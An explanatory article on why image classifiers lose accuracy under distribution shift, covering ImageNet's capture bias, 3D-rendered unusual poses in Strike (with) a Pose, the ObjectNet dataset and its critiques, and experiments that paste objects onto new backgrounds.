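# Why image classifiers fail on unfamiliar orientations and backgrounds, and what that means for using them in the field

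## What does it mean for operating conditions to differ from training data?

An image classifier is a computer program that names what a picture shows, choosing from a fixed list. Each name on the list is a class, and the correct name for a particular picture is its label. To build a modern classifier, engineers collect pictures that people have already labelled, called the training set, and run a procedure that adjusts millions of numbers inside a neural network until its answers on those pictures mostly match the labels. People then use the classifier on unlabelled pictures, such as frames from a car's camera or X-rays from a hospital. Its operating conditions are the places, viewpoints, sensors, lighting and objects involved in that use. Accuracy often falls when these differ from the training set, and it can fall sharply when familiar objects appear at odd angles or in odd surroundings.

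### Scores, and the dataset behind many of them

To estimate how well a classifier will do, developers test it on labelled pictures that they kept out of training, called the held-out test set. For each picture, the classifier computes one number per class, and the numbers add up to one. The class with the largest number is the classifier's answer, and that number is its confidence score. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the answer matches the label. Researchers also report top-5 error, which *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) defines as the proportion of pictures whose true class is not among the five highest-scoring ones.

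Much of the research on these failures uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories. The builders typed category names into image search engines, in several languages, and paid online workers to confirm that each picture showed the right thing. A yearly contest used 1,000 of the categories, and research papers that mention "ImageNet" usually mean this smaller set, which has 1,281,167 training pictures, 50,000 for validation (checking a model during development) and 100,000 for the final test. The organisers gathered the validation and test pictures by the same method as the training pictures and divided them at random, so a contest score measures performance on more pictures of the same kind.

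### Why a score belongs to one distribution

A distribution gives the probability of meeting each possible pair of a picture x and a label y. Let P be the distribution behind the training and test sets, and Q the one in the field. Let h be the classifier, and let the loss ℓ(y, h(x)) be a penalty of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected error under P is the average penalty, with each pair weighted by its probability:

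err(h, P) = Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(y, h(x)), summing over all pairs (x, y).

Accuracy is one minus this error. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) starts from a more general version of the same definition, with one expected error for the source of the training data and another for the target. A random test set from P gives an estimate of err(h, P), which is very good if the set is large. With 50,000 pictures and a true accuracy of 93.7%, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point.

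The error in the field, err(h, Q), uses the same classifier and penalties but weights pictures by their probability under Q instead of P. Suppose Q includes buses lying on their sides and P never produces one. The test set then contains no such pictures, so the test score is the same whether the classifier would get all of them right or all of them wrong. Testing on another million pictures from P would not reveal which. Chen and Xia prove the corresponding formal result that where the source distribution has no data, it does not determine the probabilities of the labels, so an average that depends on them has no definite value.

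A classifier can fail in the field even when the pictures there are identical to those in its training data. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a hypothetical case in which the pictures stay the same but every "cat" becomes a "dog" and vice versa. A previously perfect classifier would then be wrong every time, and nobody could detect the change from unlabelled pictures. Any claim about the target distribution Q therefore depends on an assumption about how Q relates to the source distribution P. Chen and Xia, for example, assume that the classifier's output and the loss change only gradually as their inputs change. They then bound the target error by the source error plus measures of how far apart the two distributions are. Estimating those measures requires collecting labelled pictures from the field.

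### Which part of the distribution changes

Distribution shift is a statistical difference between the data a classifier is trained on and the data it is used on. Data from the same source as the training set are called in-distribution, and data from a different source are called out-of-distribution. Statisticians sort shifts by splitting the joint probability of a picture x and its label y into two factors. This can be done as the probability of the picture times the probability of the label given the picture, P(x) · P(y | x), or as the probability of the label times the probability of the picture given the label, P(y) · P(x | y).

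In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons, where a cat should still be labeled a cat. Unfamiliar poses and backgrounds are mostly covariate shift too, since turning a bus on its side doesn't change its correct label.

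In label shift, the class frequencies, P(y), change while the distribution of images within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. ImageNet's validation set has exactly 50 images of each class, but a family's holiday album is not balanced this way. A classifier used to sort the album will be given many pictures of dogs and hardly any of bassoons, even if each dog looks much like the dogs in its training data.

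Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the right answer for a given picture. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the correct label for a photograph of the same can may be "soda" in one state and "pop" in another. When the old labels no longer apply, adding more pictures with those labels would make the problem worse.

Real cases mix these kinds of shift. A new background is a covariate shift, and it is especially harmful when the classifier relies on a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere.

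### How an object can turn

An object's pose is its position and rotation relative to the camera. Three angles describe the rotation. If a toy car starts out facing the camera, yaw turns it about a vertical axis, bringing its side and then its back into view. Pitch tips it towards or away from the camera, showing the roof or the underside. Roll turns it about the line of sight, like a crooked painting.

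In this arrangement, roll is an in-plane rotation, in which the object turns within the picture and the same surfaces stay visible. Rotating an existing photograph can imitate it. Yaw and pitch are out-of-plane rotations, which turn the object in depth and bring other sides into view. Rotating a photograph can't reproduce these because it can't add surfaces missing from the original, such as the underside of a car.

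Even in-plane rotation causes errors. In *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017), a study of vision for the iCub robot, a person turned objects at a steady speed while keeping the same face towards the camera. The network failed at regular intervals, when the objects had turned away from the vertical. In ImageNet, mugs and soap dispensers mostly stand on tables.

### Rare conditions and missing ones

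Distribution shift can refer to two different situations, and the difference affects what a developer can do. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, treats a distribution as a weighted mixture of domains, such as hospitals or cameras. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, and only the weights change. In domain generalization, none of the test domains occur in training.

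Changing the weights is enough to wreck a score. Take a classifier with 95% accuracy on usual poses and 30% on unusual ones (invented figures, but they make the arithmetic plain). If 2% of the test pictures show unusual poses, the test score is

0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 30% = 93.7%.

If 30% of the pictures in the field show unusual poses, accuracy there is

0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 30% = 75.5%.

The model was just as bad at unusual poses during testing, but the test contained too few of them for this to show. It gets 630 of 10,000 test pictures wrong, and 140 of those are unusual poses. In the field, it gets 2,450 of 10,000 pictures wrong, and 2,100 of those are unusual poses. Developers who go by the test score also have little reason to fix the weakness. Raising accuracy on unusual poses from 30% to 95% would lift the score by only 1.3 points, and a drop to zero would lower it by 0.6.

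A developer who suspects this kind of shift can adjust for it with existing data by scoring each condition separately, estimating how common each will be in the field, and recomputing the average. But if the test contains no unusual poses, the score is 95% however the classifier handles them, and there are no results for those poses to reweight. Dive into Deep Learning describes the same problem with the standard correction for covariate shift, which weights each training example by the ratio of its probability in the field to its probability in training. For a picture that can occur in the field but never occurs in training, the ratio is infinite. The same chapter describes a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the frame, because the training set had none.

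The two situations are hard to distinguish in practice. Koh and colleagues note that a domain may be present in training at a very low frequency. Having a few upside-down chairs among a million photographs is probably more like having none than having enough.

### Why photographs from the web are narrow

ImageNet's pictures come from people who chose what to photograph, how to frame it and which shot to post. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large library of 3D models, points out, for example, that few people would crouch on the floor behind a television to photograph it. *OOWL500* (2021) adds that images with poor lighting, poor focus or motion blur are also hard to collect from the web in quantity.

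Psychologists define the canonical view of an object as the one that people rate highest, imagine first and pick as the best photograph. It corresponds to the canonical pose, the term used here for the usual upright view in which people photograph the object. In *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections*, Mezuman and Weiss tested whether the same views are most common online. They took twelve kinds of object from an older laboratory study, downloaded between 100 and 400 Google results for each and sorted them by viewpoint. For eleven of the twelve, the most common view online was the one that people had preferred in the laboratory, or its mirror image. For the horse, it was the second favourite in the laboratory. An automatic version of the method showed similar preferences in ImageNet.

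They found that many of the canonical views of dogs were from the dog's own height, although people usually see dogs from above. Web photographs therefore don't always reflect what people see most. Even if a classifier is meant to work at a standing person's eye level, web photographs may not match its view.

ImageNet pictures also vary little in framing. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) plotted the centres of the labelled objects in ImageNet's validation pictures and found them clustered around the middle of the frame and rarely in the corners. They found that the object fills about half the picture on average, while Russakovsky and colleagues had earlier put the figure at 35.8%. By either estimate, the object fills far more of the picture than a pedestrian at the end of a street would.

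### The 2011 warning

Torralba and Efros (2011) raised the problem in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, before neural networks became dominant in the field. They trained a simple classifier to identify which dataset a picture came from, using 1,000 pictures from each of twelve datasets. It was right 39% of the time, where guessing would give 8%. Differences in subject matter could explain part of that, since some datasets favoured city streets and others single objects. So they repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, and the classifier still scored 61% against a chance level of 20%. Caltech-101's cars mostly appeared from the side, and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

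Being able to tell datasets apart shows that their distributions differ, but not that the difference affects object recognition. Their second experiment tested this by training car classifiers on each of six datasets and testing each one on all six. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without, had a mean of 53.4% when training and test data came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they did not. Every dataset counts equally as a test set in both averages, so differences in dataset difficulty do not explain the drop. The drop varied widely with the training data. Classifiers trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9% to 26.7%, while those trained on PASCAL, which has more varied viewpoints, fell only from 35.2% to 32.6%.

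Torralba and Efros suspected several causes of bias in image datasets. Selection bias comes from where the pictures were found, and capture bias comes from photographers' habits. They noted, for example, that a web search for "mug" returned almost nothing but mugs with the handle on the right. Labellers may also disagree about what a category covers. Finally, the negative set, the pictures that stand for "everything else", may leave out important scenes. If it doesn't include plenty of water scenes without boats, a boat detector may learn to detect water.

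Their 2011 study used hand-designed features and small datasets, but much larger collections still differ in ways a network can detect. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the test with modern networks and three huge, varied web collections. The network identified the right collection for 84.7% of new pictures, against 33.3% by chance. With six collections, it was right for 69.2%. When Liu and He instead drew the supposedly different datasets from a single collection, the task quickly became intractable, as it should if there is no difference to find.

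Comparing datasets can miss a bias they all share, and Torralba and Efros mentioned in passing that capture bias may be much the same in all of them. If photographers everywhere stand mugs upright, a classifier trained on one web collection and tested on another may never encounter a mug on its side. Testing it on such mugs requires pictures that people wouldn't think to post, and in 2019 researchers began to make them in bulk.

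## What did the 2019 experiments on unusual orientations find?

Two groups of researchers published large tests of unusual orientations in 2019. One group bought 3D computer models of familiar objects and generated images of them from all angles. The other paid thousands of people to put household objects in awkward positions at home and photograph them. Both groups tested networks that did well on ImageNet, and both found that accuracy fell sharply. The pictures were unusual in other ways too, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from orientation.

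### Thirty objects and six numbers

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) looked for poses that make a network misname a familiar object. They posted the study in 2018 and published it at a computer vision conference in 2019. They bought about 100 3D models from online marketplaces and kept the 30 best, one for each of 30 ImageNet classes. Twenty were vehicles, such as a school bus, a fire engine and a jeep. The other ten were things that might appear in a street, such as a traffic light, a park bench, an umbrella and a German shepherd. Each model is a mesh of small flat triangles (9,908 on average), wrapped in detailed images that supply colour and texture.

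A renderer is a program that turns such a model into a picture. Its inputs are the object's shape and surface, the background, the camera, the lighting and the object's pose. Alcorn and colleagues kept everything except the pose fixed during a search. A pose takes six numbers. Three are the angles of yaw, pitch and roll. The other three, x, y and z, move the object sideways, up or down, and towards the camera or away from it. To apply a pose, the program rotates every corner v of every triangle and then shifts it:

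v′ = R_yaw · R_pitch · R_roll · v + (x, y, z),

where each R is a 3 × 3 matrix that performs one of the rotations.

The main network in the study was Inception-v3, a Google classifier with a top-1 accuracy of 77.45% on ImageNet. Before looking for failures, Alcorn and colleagues checked that it could recognise their 3D models in ordinary views. They rendered each object upright against a white background in 36 views, turning it in 30-degree steps of yaw at each of three distances. Inception-v3 got 83.23% of these pictures right, with an average confidence of 0.78. This was higher than its ImageNet score, but the researchers had also used recognition by the network as one of the tests for choosing which models to keep.

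### Three million poses per object

To see how the network did over the whole range of poses, Alcorn and colleagues simply drew poses at random. Each angle could take any value in the full circle. The depth z could take any value in a range of 28 units. The limits for x and y were ±s, where

s = d · tan(8.213°).

Here d is the distance from the camera, and 8.213° is half the camera's angle of view, so the object's centre always stayed in the frame. They sampled a million poses for each object under each of three lighting levels, this time against a plain grey background.

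Inception-v3 correctly classified 3.09% of the poses for the median object, which is the source of the often repeated claim that networks misclassify 97% of poses. Accuracy varied a lot between objects. It was 49.88% for the umbrella, 26.32% for the street sign, 3.48% for the school bus and 0.29% for the jeep. The mean over all 30 objects was about 7%. Lighting made little difference. For the median object, accuracy at the best and worst lighting levels differed by 2.29 percentage points.

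Accuracy was below 1% for eight objects, all of them road vehicles: the jeep, moving van, beach wagon, minivan, minibus, pickup, tow truck and police van. ImageNet has a separate class for each of these, so a network that labels a minivan a minibus is marked wrong. Some of the errors must be near misses of this kind, but many were far from the correct class. Inception-v3 labeled a rendered motor scooter "parachute" and a rendered school bus "punching bag", both with a confidence that rounds to 1.0. Among errors with a confidence of at least 0.7, the median object received 240 different wrong labels, and the 30 objects together received 797 of the 1,000 available. The network's confidence was usually lower when it was wrong, with a median of 0.21 against 0.41 when it was right.

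Alcorn and colleagues also ran the search on five balls, which look much the same from every side. Inception-v3 was wrong on only 4 or 5% of the poses of three soccer balls. It was wrong on 47% for a volleyball and 48% for a ping-pong ball, but its wrong answers were often reasonable, such as "golf ball". These results fit the idea that rotation is a large part of the problem. However, the researchers point out that a soccer ball's black and white pattern is also unusually easy to recognise, so its low error rate may not be due to its shape alone.

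### How small a change is enough

A separate experiment measured how sensitive correct classifications were to changes in pose. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 random poses that the network had classified correctly. They then tried 100 random new values for one of the six numbers, keeping the other five fixed, and recorded how often the network failed and the smallest change that made it fail. The figures below are medians.

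| What changed | New values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position (x) | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Height in the frame (y) | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Depth (z) | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

For a typical starting pose, 8 degrees was the smallest change in pitch that caused an error in 100 random tries, which doesn't mean that every 8-degree tilt breaks recognition. The starting poses also came from the random search, so many of them were probably already unusual, and the network may have been close to getting them wrong. It was much more robust on upright objects. In the check on ordinary views, it still got 83% right with yaw varying through all 360 degrees.

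The experiment showed that the network's correct answers were confined to small ranges of orientations. Alcorn and colleagues plotted its answers for 15 four-wheeled vehicles while varying only pitch and roll. The network misclassified all 15 at 83% of the sampled combinations.

### Searching for a particular mistake

Random poses show how common errors are. Alcorn and colleagues also wanted to know whether they could find a pose that produces a particular wrong answer, for example a pose in which the fire engine comes out as a bobsled. Let w be the six pose numbers, φ everything that stays fixed, R(w; φ) the rendered picture, and f_t the network's confidence in the wrong class t. The search looks for

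w* = the w that maximises f_t(R(w; φ)).

The standard method for such problems is to compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change in w helps most, then take a small step in that direction and repeat. This is difficult with ordinary renderers because a pixel either shows a triangle or doesn't, and the abrupt change between the two has no useful derivative.

One way around this is to estimate the gradient by finite differences. The program renders the object with one number slightly raised, renders it again with the number slightly lowered, and compares the results:

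∂L/∂wᵢ ≈ [L(wᵢ + h/2) − L(wᵢ − h/2)] / h, with h = 0.001.

L is a loss that falls as the confidence in class t rises. The program estimates how L changes with each number, adjusts them all slightly to reduce L, and stops after 100 steps. It stores each angle as a cosine and a sine because 0 and 360 degrees are the same rotation, so it works with nine numbers. The alternative is a differentiable renderer, which smooths over jumps in the output so that calculus gives an approximate gradient directly.

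Alcorn and colleagues compared finite differences and a differentiable renderer with random search. For each object, they targeted the 50 most frequent wrong labels and made 50 attempts at each. In the median case, finite differences reached the target in 92% of attempts, random search in 78%, and the differentiable renderer in only 32%, because its gradients were noisy. The 32% isn't strictly comparable, since that renderer also handled lighting and surfaces differently. The 78% is perhaps the most interesting figure, because it means someone could usually get the network to make a chosen common mistake by trying poses at random.

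### Whether other networks fail on the same pictures

For each object, Alcorn and colleagues chose 1,350 pictures that Inception-v3 had misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9, and tested two other ImageNet classifiers on them. The median error rate was 99.9% for AlexNet, an older network, and 99.4% for ResNet-50.

These figures are weaker evidence that the networks share a weakness than they seem, because elsewhere in the study AlexNet misclassifies 99.67% of random poses of the same 30 objects. A network that misclassifies nearly every pose will also misclassify nearly every pose that fools Inception-v3. The wrong labels are better evidence. ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of its errors, and AlexNet did so in 10.1%, far more often than chance would produce among a thousand classes.

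The test on YOLOv3 is more convincing because it has a proper comparison. YOLOv3 is an object detector, a program that finds objects in a picture, draws a box around each and names it. It was trained on MS COCO, a dataset with only 80 classes. Alcorn and colleagues used the 13 objects that belong to the classes of both YOLOv3 and Inception-v3 and that YOLOv3 recognised well in ordinary views. YOLOv3 was right on 81.03% of the random poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and confidently, but on only 24.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified.

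YOLOv3 also provides a check on the near misses between types of vehicle, because "car" is its correct label for both a beach wagon and a police van. It detected a car in 100% of the easy random poses of the beach wagon and 83% of those of the police van, but in only 17% and 4% of the difficult pictures. Narrow class definitions can't be the main explanation for failures like these.

### Adding the odd poses to the training set

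To test whether adding unusual poses to the training set would help, Alcorn and colleagues trained an AlexNet on ImageNet plus 1,300 difficult pictures of each of the 30 objects, then tested it on a million new random poses per object. The median error rate on those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other 3D models that the network had not seen in training, from classes already in the set, the error rate fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

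The network's accuracy rose from almost nothing to 93% on the objects it had trained on, but only to 11% on new objects of the same kinds. It had mostly learned to recognise those 30 particular objects, so training on one fire engine seen from below did little to help it recognise another from that angle.

This was a weak test of the remedy, though, for several reasons that Alcorn and colleagues list. They used only one 3D model per class. The added pictures all had a grey background and the ImageNet photographs didn't, so the network could have used the grey to tell the two sets apart. It would then only have had to distinguish 30 objects, which may be possible without learning much about their shape. Putting the odd poses into 30 new classes made this easier (either the old class or the new one counted as correct). The researchers suspected that many more 3D models might give better results,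 but no large public collection of sufficient quality existed at the time.

### Rendered pictures and grey backgrounds

The network's 83% score on ordinary views is some evidence that the computer graphics alone did not cause its failures. Alcorn and colleagues also made 56 pairs, each with a real photograph and a rendered picture of the same kind of object in the same pose and setting. Inception-v3 gave the same top answer for both pictures in 71.43% of the pairs. This agreement is fairly good, but in more than a quarter of the pairs the graphics, or small mismatches in pose or object, changed the answer.

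The researchers also started from real photographs. They collected 150 from the internet that Inception-v3 had misclassified and rendered their own 3D models in the same poses. Where the photograph looked unlike anything in ImageNet, the network also got 98.3% of the renders wrong. Where the photograph looked ordinary, it got about 45% of the renders right, so the 3D models were if anything easier to classify than the real objects. In one photograph in the study, the network labelled a real school bus "snowplow" with a confidence of 0.92. Filming a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from strange angles produced more such errors. These results show that the failures occur with real objects, but they don't show how often, because the researchers chose pictures that the network had misclassified.

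Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) ran a fairer comparison in *3DB*, a toolkit for testing vision systems with rendered scenes. They used 3D models of a real room and of objects they could put in it. For each object, they chose five rendered scenes that a ResNet-18 classifier got right and five that it got wrong. Then they rebuilt each scene in the real room and photographed it, using a phone app to line up the camera. The network was right on both versions or wrong on both 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, whose reflections are difficult to simulate. So rendered pictures are a good guide to where a network will fail, though perhaps one in seven results will differ in a real photograph.

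The grey background is a more awkward problem. Alcorn and colleagues chose it to test recognition of the object itself, since a network can sometimes guess the label from the scenery. But they had used white for the ordinary views, so both the background and the pose changed between the 83.23% and 3.09% results.

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) later reused the same rendering method. They put each object in front of two suitable real scenes and one grey field, and used the same three backgrounds for the upright and rotated versions. Rotation still caused a large loss of accuracy. Replacing the real scenes with grey also lowered most networks' accuracy on the rotated objects, so Alcorn and colleagues' choice of background probably reduced their accuracy figure somewhat.

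### What the 3% is a percentage of

The most serious problem with the 3.09% figure is the set of poses behind it. In the ordinary views, the object was 4, 6 or 8 units from the camera. In the random poses, the depth varied over 28 units, so more than 70% of the random pictures showed the object from farther away than any of the ordinary ones. An object at 28 units takes up about a twelfth of the area it does at 8. The random poses could also cut objects off, since only the centre had to be in the frame. A bus close to the camera and off to one side may be mostly outside the picture.

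Some views don't show enough to identify the object. Abbas and Deny give the example of a jeep seen from underneath, which could be almost any car. Alcorn and colleagues didn't measure how many of their random pictures people could name. Their 3.09% is the accuracy over a mathematically defined space of poses, so it would be wrong to quote it as the accuracy on views that people find easy or that a car's camera is likely to capture.

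Small size can't explain all the failures, however. The soccer balls went through the same random search, with the same range of distances and positions, and the network still got about 95% right. Being small or off-centre was not enough to make the network fail, at least for an object with a bold pattern.

Abbas and Deny's experiment shows the effect of rotation alone more clearly. They used 17 objects, centred each one, chose a sensible size by hand and turned it around one axis at a time in steps of two degrees. They kept only objects that ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when they were within 10 degrees of upright. They then tested 38 networks, most of them newer than Inception-v3. Accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points lower on the rotated objects than on the upright ones, with an average drop of 29.5 points. The networks did worst at around 90 degrees.

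Turning the objects around all three axes at once lowered each network's accuracy by a further 6 to 16.5 points. Varying their size as well brought the total drop from the upright pictures to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, multiplying the accuracy under rotation alone by the accuracy under scaling alone predicted the combined result well. For example, using invented figures, a network that gets 50% right when objects are rotated and 40% right when they are small would be expected to get about 20% right when they are both.

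That rule largely explains why Inception-v3 scored near 3%. The random search combined arbitrary rotation, distance and position in nearly every picture, and the losses multiplied. A 30-point drop from rotation alone is much smaller than an 80-point drop, but it would still matter a great deal in any system that regularly encountered overturned objects.

People are much better at recognizing objects in unusual poses than the networks of the time were, if they have long enough to look. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka and Abbas, 2024) found that human accuracy fell to the level of the networks when people saw the pictures only briefly.

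### ObjectNet: asking people to pose the objects

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet* (2019), avoided the question of graphics by collecting new photographs. They wanted to break the usual links between an object and the way people photograph it, so that their test set would have the kind of controls used in other sciences.

The 5,982 participants were recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person picked an object they had at home from a short list. They saw no example pictures, because these might have influenced which kind of chair or mug they chose. Instructions on their phone then specified which room to take the object to (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), how to rotate it, and whether to photograph it from above, from the side or at 45 degrees. The software chose the room, rotation and camera angle at random, with 50 possible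 rotations. The phone showed the rotation using a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. The box turned from the object's usual position into the required one, then stayed on the camera screen as a guide. Participants got the rotation right to within about 20 degrees.

Barbu and colleagues received 95,824 pictures and rejected about 48% of them. In many cases people had photographed a screen instead of an object, or used the wrong room. The final set has 50,000 pictures in 313 classes, about 160 per class. It has no matching training set, and the licence forbids anyone to train a network on it. Each picture has a red border one pixel wide so that researchers can detect copies in training data. Testers have to remove the border.

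ImageNet shares 113 of the 313 classes, which made a direct comparison possible. Barbu and colleagues took six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), and compared their accuracy on these classes in the two datasets. ObjectNet accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower, by both the top-1 and the top-5 measure. ResNet-152, for example, had a top-1 accuracy of 29%. Newer networks did better than older ones on both datasets, but the gap between the datasets stayed about the same over those six years. (Networks trained on far more data came later.)

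The pictures were easy in some respects, since objects were mostly near the centre with little in front of them. In a preliminary test, seven people correctly identified the objects about 95% of the time. Their consistent mistakes involved unusual examples of a class and viewpoints that hid what the object was.

### Rotation, viewpoint and room

Barbu and colleagues had a record of each picture's rotation, viewpoint and room, so they could compare accuracy across conditions. They report that ResNet-152's accuracy differed between the best and worst conditions by 20 points for rotation and by 15 each for viewpoint and background. Using only the favourable conditions, they say, would bring accuracy most of the way back to the ImageNet level, and they conclude that the controls explain the drop.

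The reported gaps between conditions overstate the effects of room and viewpoint, possibly by a lot, because the study ranked the conditions from best to worst separately for each class and then averaged the ranked results. Ranking creates a gap even if the condition has no effect, because one room will always come out on top by luck. For example, if a class has 160 pictures, 40 from each room, and the network's true accuracy is 29% in all four rooms, chance would typically leave about 15 percentage points between the best room and the worst, which is as large as the gap in the study. The same calculation for three viewpoints gives about 10 points. Luck would have a smaller effect for classes that the network almost always gets wrong, so this doesn't show that the room made no difference.

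Another problem with the figure for rotation is that 160 pictures spread over 50 rotations give each class only about three pictures per rotation, and Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that some classes have no pictures for some rotations. Some objects are also harder to balance on their edge than others, so the rotations still depend on the class. The rendered experiments are better evidence for the effect of rotation itself, because the researchers could turn an object without changing anything else.

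Barbu and colleagues gave another argument that ObjectNet's difficulty comes from its controls rather than from a quirk of its photographs. A network should get used to a quirk, such as the look of phone pictures, after a few examples. They therefore made a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and fine-tuned ResNet-152, training it a little further on the new pictures. On the 113 shared classes, top-1 accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per class, 45% with sixteen, and 50% with 64, about half the dataset. By comparison, an earlier survey of eleven other datasets found that eight pictures per class typically add about 37 points.

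The gains are small, but they don't prove the point. On most of those other datasets, the network has to learn a new list of classes, so it starts from a low score and has more to gain from its first few examples. Barbu and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of ResNet-152, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. If those features don't contain enough information about a chair lying on its back, adjusting the last layer can't supply it. Retraining the whole network might have helped more.

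### How much comes back when the object is cropped

Ali Borji, a vision researcher, thought the test itself was partly responsible for the low scores. In *ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020), he objected that Barbu and colleagues had used classifiers, which give one answer for a whole picture, on scenes that contain several objects. If a picture labelled "mug" also shows a kettle, the answer "kettle" counts as an error. ImageNet has such pictures too, but Borji judged ObjectNet's to be more cluttered. Accepting any of the classifier's top five answers helps, but all five can still name other objects in the scene.

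His full reanalysis, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021), tested this by cropping the pictures. He drew a box by hand around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 ObjectNet pictures from the 113 shared classes, and gave six networks only the part inside the box. Their accuracy was about 10 to 15 percentage points higher than Barbu and colleagues had published for whole pictures.

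That comparison, however, mixes results from two different programs. The original code wasn't available, and Borji's program scored lower than the published figures on whole pictures. This may be because it didn't use the common method of averaging the network's answers over several altered copies of each picture. When he used his program on both whole and cropped pictures, cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. For bananas, accuracy rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

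So a substantial part of the 40-to-45-point drop in accuracy has to do with the object's position and size in the picture and what else is there. But Borji estimated that even if cropping added 30 points to the best published results, accuracy on ObjectNet would remain at least 15 points below accuracy on ImageNet. He agreed with Barbu and colleagues that networks do badly on the dataset.

Some of the accuracy that cropping recovers may be unrelated to distribution shift. In a small experiment on ten classes from MS COCO, Borji trained one copy of ResNet-18 on whole pictures, one on cropped objects and one on objects cut out and placed on a dark background. He tested each copy on the same kind of picture it had trained on. Accuracy was lowest on whole pictures, at 66.9%, even though that copy had trained on similarly cluttered scenes. It was 78% on cropped objects and 80.3% on cut-out objects.

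Orientation doesn't explain all of the remaining gap either. While drawing his boxes, Borji found pictures with wrong labels, objects half hidden by the hand holding them, and objects too dimly lit to make out. He also found pairs of classes that are easy to confuse, such as envelope and letter, or padlock and combination lock. These were informal observations, and he didn't count how many pictures had each problem. He also questioned the comparison with people. The seven annotators had listed the objects in a whole scene rather than naming one isolated object, so the 95% doesn't measure how well people would do on his cropped pictures.

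A person who already knew the answer drew the boxes, but a system in use would have to find the object by itself. Cropping also removes competing objects, enlarges the one that matters and takes away most of the background, and Borji's results don't show how much each of these changes contributes. Measuring the effect of the background requires pictures in which the background changes while the object stays the same.

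## How much do image classifiers rely on the background?

ObjectNet gave only an uncertain estimate of the background's effect. Other researchers have measured it by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers are 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate when the new background comes from a random class than when it comes from the object's own class. They do much worse when someone picks the background to cause an error. Wildlife cameras provide a more realistic test, because each one photographs the same scene for months. Classifiers trained on photographs from some of these cameras make many more mistakes on photographs from others, although the background is not the only difference between cameras.

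### Pasting objects onto other backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a dataset called ImageNet-9 by sorting ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, musical instrument, primate and fish). Each class has 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures. ImageNet marks the object with a box in many photographs, and the researchers used a program called GrabCut to trace the object's outline inside that box. They removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. To make a background without the object, they covered the box with copies of a strip from elsewhere in the same picture.

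They then pasted each object onto a background from its own class and, separately, onto one from a random class. The background gap is the difference between the two scores:

background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random-class backgrounds.

Comparing pasted pictures with ordinary photographs would overstate the effect of the background, because pasting leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the old background. One ImageNet network classified 96.2% of ordinary photographs correctly. When objects were pasted onto new backgrounds, it scored 82.3% with backgrounds from the same class and 76.3% with random ones. The difference between those two pasted sets, called the background gap, is 6 points. The other 14 points of the total drop of about 20 come from the pasting itself or from the loss of the object's exact original setting.

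The gap ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points across five networks trained on ImageNet, and the least accurate network had the largest gap. Xiao and colleagues trained five more networks on only the nine broad classes, and these had gaps of 12.6 to 22 points. The researchers couldn't fully explain why these gaps were larger. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by just 2.3 points, and adding more pictures of the same classes made no noticeable difference.

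A network can also classify a fair number of images correctly from the background alone. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on pictures with a box covering the object, then tested them on ordinary photographs. The networks got between 42% and 49% right, where guessing would give 11%. Some of this may come from the size and shape of the box, which are clues to the object. A network trained only on objects against black, with no scenery, still got about 23% of the background-only pictures right.

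### Choosing the worst background

The background gap is an average over random backgrounds, but Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most harmful ones. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's.

This error rate is higher than randomly chosen backgrounds would produce, because the search needed only one success per object. But some backgrounds caused errors on many objects. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. A classifier used with a fixed camera facing a similar background could do far worse than the average gap suggests.

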